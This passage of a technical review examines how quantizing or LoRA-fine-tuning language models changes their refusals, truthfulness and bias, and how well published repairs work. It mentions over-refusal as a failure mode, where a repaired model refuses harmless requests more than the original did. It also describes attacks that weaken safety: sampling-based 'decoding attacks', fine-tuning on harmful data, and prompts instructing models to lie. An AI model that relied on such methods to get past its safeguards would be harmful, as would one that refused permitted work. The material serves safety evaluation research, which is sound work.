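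Refusal rates can be a poor guide to other behaviour. Bonsai still refused 98.8 percent of directly harmful requests, but it explicitly declined to continue only 2.9 percent of the stereotyped articles, compared with 26.1 percent for full-precision Qwen. Gemma's 2.22-bit copy kept most of its refusals to continue and answered every ambiguous BBQ question correctly, but it largely stopped writing corrections into the articles. A developer who tested only refusals of directly harmful requests and multiple-choice bias would have seen changes of at most 8 points in these two models and would have missed the loss of corrections.

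### Truthfulness and personality

Quantizing a model to 4 bits also mostly preserves its truthfulness. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements as true or false. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97.2 percent of simple statements correctly in 16 bits, 95.1 percent with AWQ and 96.8 percent with GPTQ. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 38.6 percent to 36.5 with AWQ and 36.3 with GPTQ, a difference of about 18 questions.

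The one clear exception at 4 bits was the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent on statements joined by "and", while the GPTQ copy scored 93.4. As with refusals, the effect depended on the build as well as the number of bits. The same was true at 2 bits, where one copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.0 percent on negated statements, almost the same as the original, and another scored 49.4.

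Fu and colleagues also found that quantized models often gave false answers when prompted to be a dishonest assistant that always lies. Measurements of the models' activations suggested that they still distinguished true statements from false ones. Since the models were following an instruction to lie, their false answers would be evidence of damage from rounding only if the 16-bit originals lied less under the same prompts.

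Answers to personality questionnaires show a similar threshold. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) tested quantized models with questions based on the Myers-Briggs test. Their answers were largely stable at 4 bits, but at 2 bits they matched the answers at other precisions less closely and were harder to steer.

### Item-level changes and sampling noise

Individual answers often change even when averages stay stable, but some of those changes would have happened without rounding. Hua and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer, so sampling can't explain the changes they found. Ferrara drew five random replies to each prompt. For 9 to 13 percent of the eight-language prompts, Qwen's 8-bit to 4-bit builds differed from the full-precision model in whether any of the five replies endorsed the stereotype. Sampling the full-precision model again would be expected to produce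 about as many differences. Only the 1-bit model's figure was clearly higher than expected, at 22.2 percent compared with 16.6.

An experiment registered in August 2026 tests whether quantization changes behaviour that some researchers consider relevant to a model's welfare. It gives Qwen3-4B a tool for ending unpleasant conversations and also measures how much frustration the model expresses after its work is rejected six times. The registered predictions are that the model's behaviour will change on more items than it would from random sampling alone, that the averages will shift in either direction, and that both effects will grow as the number of bits falls. The main test uses 154 scenarios and can reliably detect only a shift of about 13 percentage points or more in how often the model ends the conversation, so a null result wouldn't rule out a smaller effect. The plan excludes empty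 and repetitive replies, which a judge might mistake for distress.

No published study appears to test how rounding affects moral judgement or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that verdicts on the same conflict can shift when the narrator's framing or the question's format changes. Verdicts that change so easily probably have narrow margins, so rounding should flip many of them. To isolate the effect of rounding, an experimenter would have to keep the wording and format fixed and compare the rounded copy's changes with those from running the original model again.

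## What repair methods restore

If protecting one part of a damaged model brings its refusals back, that part probably matters for refusal. Published repairs for quantized models and LoRA adapters can therefore be used to test what rounding or fine-tuning removed. But a repair is informative only if it beats simpler remedies, such as storing the model in more bits, and restores the model's original behaviour instead of making it refuse more requests of every kind.

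### Pushing the rounded model away from its base

Some researchers think rounding pulls a chat model back towards its pretrained base, though the evidence in the section on 4-bit fine-tuning supports this idea only weakly. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) based a repair method on it in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding weights alone.

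Their method extends OSTQuant, a quantizer that multiplies each weight matrix by a transformation and the incoming activations by its inverse. At full precision the two cancel, but a good choice makes the numbers easier to round. Wee and colleagues choose the transformations by minimising

KL(aligned ‖ rounded) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ rounded)

The first term pulls the rounded model's probabilities for the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens towards those of the aligned model. The second pushes its probabilities away from those of the pretrained model on the 500 tokens where the aligned and pretrained models differ most. The method needs only 128 passages of Wikipedia text and no safety data. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

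| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Aligned, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| With the push, 4-bit | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The repair recovered about half of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B but only a tenth in Qwen2-7B. In the Llama model, three objectives without the push scored between 57.2 and 58.0 in the same software, so the push seems to be responsible for the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because Wee and colleagues compared settings on the same model and benchmark used for the headline result. Their chosen α of 0.75 scored 60.1, while the other four values they tried averaged 58.6.

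SafetyBench scores also poorly predict whether a model will refuse harmful requests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, GPTQ quantization lowered Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5 to 34.7 percent, but raised its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. Wee and colleagues did test Qwen2-7B directly on harmful requests, and their method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared.

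Pushing a model away from its pretrained base affects everything that fine-tuning changed, including style and format, so the result doesn't establish that rounding returns a model to its base. Moving away from the pretrained model also doesn't always make a model safer. On SafetyBench's questions about offensiveness, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B beat the aligned version, 69.4 to 56.8 percent. Pushing away from an unrelated model would be a useful control.

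A strong push away from the pretrained model can also ruin the rounded model. With α = 1 and the full vocabulary, the loss has no minimum, although Wee and colleagues state that it is lowest when the rounded model matches the aligned one. For example, if the pretrained model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the aligned model gives it 0.1, that token contributes 0.1 × log q to the loss, where q is the rounded model's probability. This contribution falls without limit as q approaches zero. When Wee and colleagues tested this version, perplexity rose to about 69,000, but restricting the push to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43.

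### Keeping critical weights in 16 bits

Critical weight protection, the repair proposed in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leaves some weights unrounded. It gives each weight a score:

score = (mean squared gradient on safety data) − β × (mean squared gradient on general data)

A weight scores highly if the safety loss is more sensitive to it than the general loss is. The method adds this score to a similar one for fairness. It then keeps the 60 percent of weights with the highest totals in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

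The resulting copy averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales and the record of which weights are protected. An ordinary 8-bit copy is smaller, so the method has to give better results than 8-bit to justify the extra size. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. HEx-PHI is a set of 300 harmful requests, MultiJail tests harmful requests in several languages, and LLM.int8() is an 8-bit format.

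| Test | 16-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | LLM.int8() | Protected AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Safe replies, MultiJail English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 90.3 |
| Safe replies, MultiJail Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 66.1 |
| Safe replies, MultiJail Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 89.1 |

The protected copy beats the 8-bit one on every row, but it also beats the 16-bit original. Preservation can't explain that, because protecting every weight would only reproduce the original. In Korean, the judge classed 58.1 percent of the original's replies as invalid, meaning irrelevant or not natural sentences. The protected copy scored 66.1 percent safe, so its share of invalid replies must have been at least 24 points lower. Much of the apparent safety gain therefore came from replies that made more sense. It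 is unclear why a partly rounded model would be more coherent than its original, though a difference in software or settings is one possible explanation.

Plain AWQ did not weaken the model's safety on the two English attack tests, so there was no loss to repair. On HEx-PHI, the original model fulfilled 29 of the 300 harmful requests and the AWQ copy fulfilled 27. Protecting 60, 40 or 20 percent of the weights lowered the count to 22, 21 or 20, respectively. These differences are too small to show which weights matter. Ranking the weights with a different formula, SNIP, gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer but higher on HEx-PHI. The setting used in the main results had the lowest attack success on Do-Not-Answer of the nine settings the researchers tried on this model, so that score may overstate how well the method works.

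One control, run only for fairness, suggests that the choice of weights matters. When the researchers reversed the fairness score and protected the weights that mattered most for general ability, the model did worse on fairness than plain AWQ, even though 60 percent of its weights were unrounded. This fits the earlier finding that the pattern of the rounding error can matter more than its size. The natural next control would be to protect a random 60 percent of the weights and test both safety and fairness.

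### Patching a model after rounding

Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, retrains the quantized model. For each prompt, it collects one reply from the 16-bit original and one from the quantized model, then uses DPO to raise the probability of the original's reply relative to the other. A mask limits training to the weights with the highest SNIP scores (the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient), and Q-resafe quantizes the learned update before adding it to the model.

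They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat after 4-bit fine-tuning on harmless conversations, and varied the share of weights that the patch could change.

| Weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Updating every weight, which doesn't require identifying the safety-critical ones, worked best. Chen and colleagues cite the 42.2 percent in the first row as evidence that identifying those weights is crucial, but that row describes a model with no patch. In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO lowered the attack success rate of a QLoRA model to 2.4 percent, the same as Q-resafe. Choosing which weights to update reduced the time from 3.8 GPU hours to 1.2 but didn't make the model safer.

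Fine-tuning probably caused most of the safety loss in these models, and the patch mostly repaired that damage. It may also have added safety that the original lacked. Across three common formats, attack success rates fell from 19.2 to 5.2 percent for LLM.int8(), from 23.9 to 5.5 percent for NF4, and from 35.2 to 6.0 percent for FP4. Such similar final rates suggest that the new training largely determined the result, regardless of how rounding had affected each model. Applying the same patch to the 16-bit original would test this. If the original also became more resistant to attacks, the patch would be ordinary safety training that also works on rounded models.

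Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ without any fine-tuning. They used a "decoding attack", which varies the sampling settings to find replies that get past the safety training. AWQ's attack success rate was 42.4 percent, 17 points above the original model's 25.1 percent under the same attack and setting. They compare AWQ's rate with 0.3 percent for the original, which gives a rise of 42 points, but that lower figure comes from a different test.

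For this case they skipped DPO and kept the critical weights in 16 bits, which brought the rate back to 25.0 percent. An 8-bit AWQ copy scored 39.1 percent, so protecting selected weights appears to work better than using more bits throughout. But the 8-bit result is hard to believe, because that copy was almost as unsafe as the 4-bit one, while other audits found little change at 8 bits. Something other than rounding error may have raised the rates of both copies, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about which weights safety depends on.

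### Using quantization to repair fine-tuning

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use the quantization step to repair an earlier loss of safety. They start with the aligned model and train a simple linear classifier at each layer to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. They then take a fine-tuned version of the model and round its weights and activations to 8 bits, adjusting the quantizer's scales and clipping limits as they go. For harmless prompts, the adjustment keeps each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, it minimises

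log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the rounded model's activation, and w and b define the classifier's boundary. This loss pushes h further onto the harmful side, so that later layers can more easily tell the request apart from a harmless one.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data in which 5 percent of the examples were harmful. The share of harmful replies was 40.4 percent after plain fine-tuning, 7.9 percent after the repair method Q-realign, and 11.0 percent after the best of the four other defences they tested. With Q-realign, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.0 to 47.2 percent. The repair took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

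The obvious control would be a plain 8-bit copy of the same fine-tuned model, which would probably have stayed close to 40 percent, since ordinary 8-bit rounding rarely changes refusals much. If so, the experiment is strong evidence that a deliberately chosen quantization error can change refusal far more than an ordinary one. But it doesn't show that the original refusals were stored in the directions the classifiers found. The method optimises the model on harmful prompts, so it is a form of safety training that works through the quantizer's settings.

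### Projecting the adapter's update

SafeLoRA repairs a fine-tuned adapter without data or further training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, usually those of a chat model and its base:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They assume that V captures what alignment added. For each adapted matrix they compute

C = VVᵀ/|V|

where |V| is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. They compare the adapter's update ΔW with CΔW, and if the two point in sufficiently different directions, they replace ΔW with CΔW.

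SafeLoRA appears to work very well when the training data are entirely harmful. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 95.8 percent with plain LoRA and 3.0 percent with SafeLoRA, the same as before fine-tuning. With SafeLoRA, its general ability score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning.

The match may be so close because C nearly deleted the adapter when Hsu and colleagues applied it to every adapted matrix in this test. C isn't a true projection, because its strength depends on the size of V. For a square matrix, the average factor by which C scales a direction equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of V's entries. If alignment changed each weight by about 0.001, C shrinks an update in an average direction to about a thousandth of its size, though it may preserve the few directions in which V is strongest. Deleting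 a harmful adapter restores safety completely, but that doesn't show that V contains the safety training.

The mixed dataset is a better test because it also teaches the model to summarize dialogue, a skill the repair should preserve. The same model was trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and about 11 percent of the adapter's layers were projected.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summary score | Attack success |
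|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 3.0% |
| LoRA | 50.7 | 45.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 49.8 | 8.8% |
| LoRA, summaries only | 49.6 | 9.7% |

Here SafeLoRA removed most of the harm and kept nearly all of the new summarization skill. The updates in the projected layers must have contributed much more to the harm than to that skill. Setting those updates to zero instead of projecting them would show whether V adds anything beyond selecting which layers to change.

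Users also have to decide how many layers to project. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting more layers generally lowers task performance further, and that Llama-3-8B needed about 35 percent of its layers projected. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also describe a trade-off between safety and task accuracy with SafeLoRA. A low harm score can simply mean that the projection removed much of what the model had learned from fine-tuning. In Tan and colleagues' test with 5 percent harmful data, SafeLoRA lowered the share of harmful replies only from 40.4 to 36.7 percent.

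A lower learning rate may preserve safety with less effort than a repair method. After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca data, SafeLoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7 to 6.7 percent. With Llama-3, however, Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate raised attack success by only about 3 percentage points, leaving almost nothing to repair. Raising the learning rate enough to weaken safety also badly damaged the model's usefulness.

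### Shielding activations during training

SaLoRA, introduced by Li, Si and colleagues in 2025, acts before the damage occurs. It runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and finds the main directions of each layer's output. If the columns of U are those directions, the adapted layer becomes

W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

leaving out the usual scaling constant. The factor I − UUᵀ removes whatever the adapter would have written along the protected directions. The layer's output there stays the same for a given input, although changes in other directions can still alter the inputs to later layers.

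Fine-tuning could still teach the model to comply through directions that SaLoRA doesn't protect. A fair test of SaLoRA needs training data that weaken refusals under plain LoRA. Otherwise there is no loss to prevent, and a higher refusal rate would mean that SaLoRA added refusals rather than preserved them.

### Telling restored safety from added safety

Most of these comparisons check the repaired model's usefulness with general ability tests or the fine-tuning task. Such tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could score well on them while refusing many more of those requests than the original. Testing for this, with XSTest for example, is especially important when a repair lowers attack success below the original's level, as critical weight protection did. A repair should restore the original model's behaviour on both harmful and harmless prompts. For Kaya's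 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which refused more than its original, a successful repair would make it refuse less.

To find where refusal is stored, an experiment would need to protect the proposed weights in one copy of the model and the same number of random weights in others. All copies should use the same amount of memory, and the comparison should include a plain 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy with smaller quantization groups. The experiment should start with a quantized model that clearly refuses less than the original when both run on the same software. The cache repairs described earlier came closer to this standard, because the researchers first rounded one layer at a time to find the sensitive ones.
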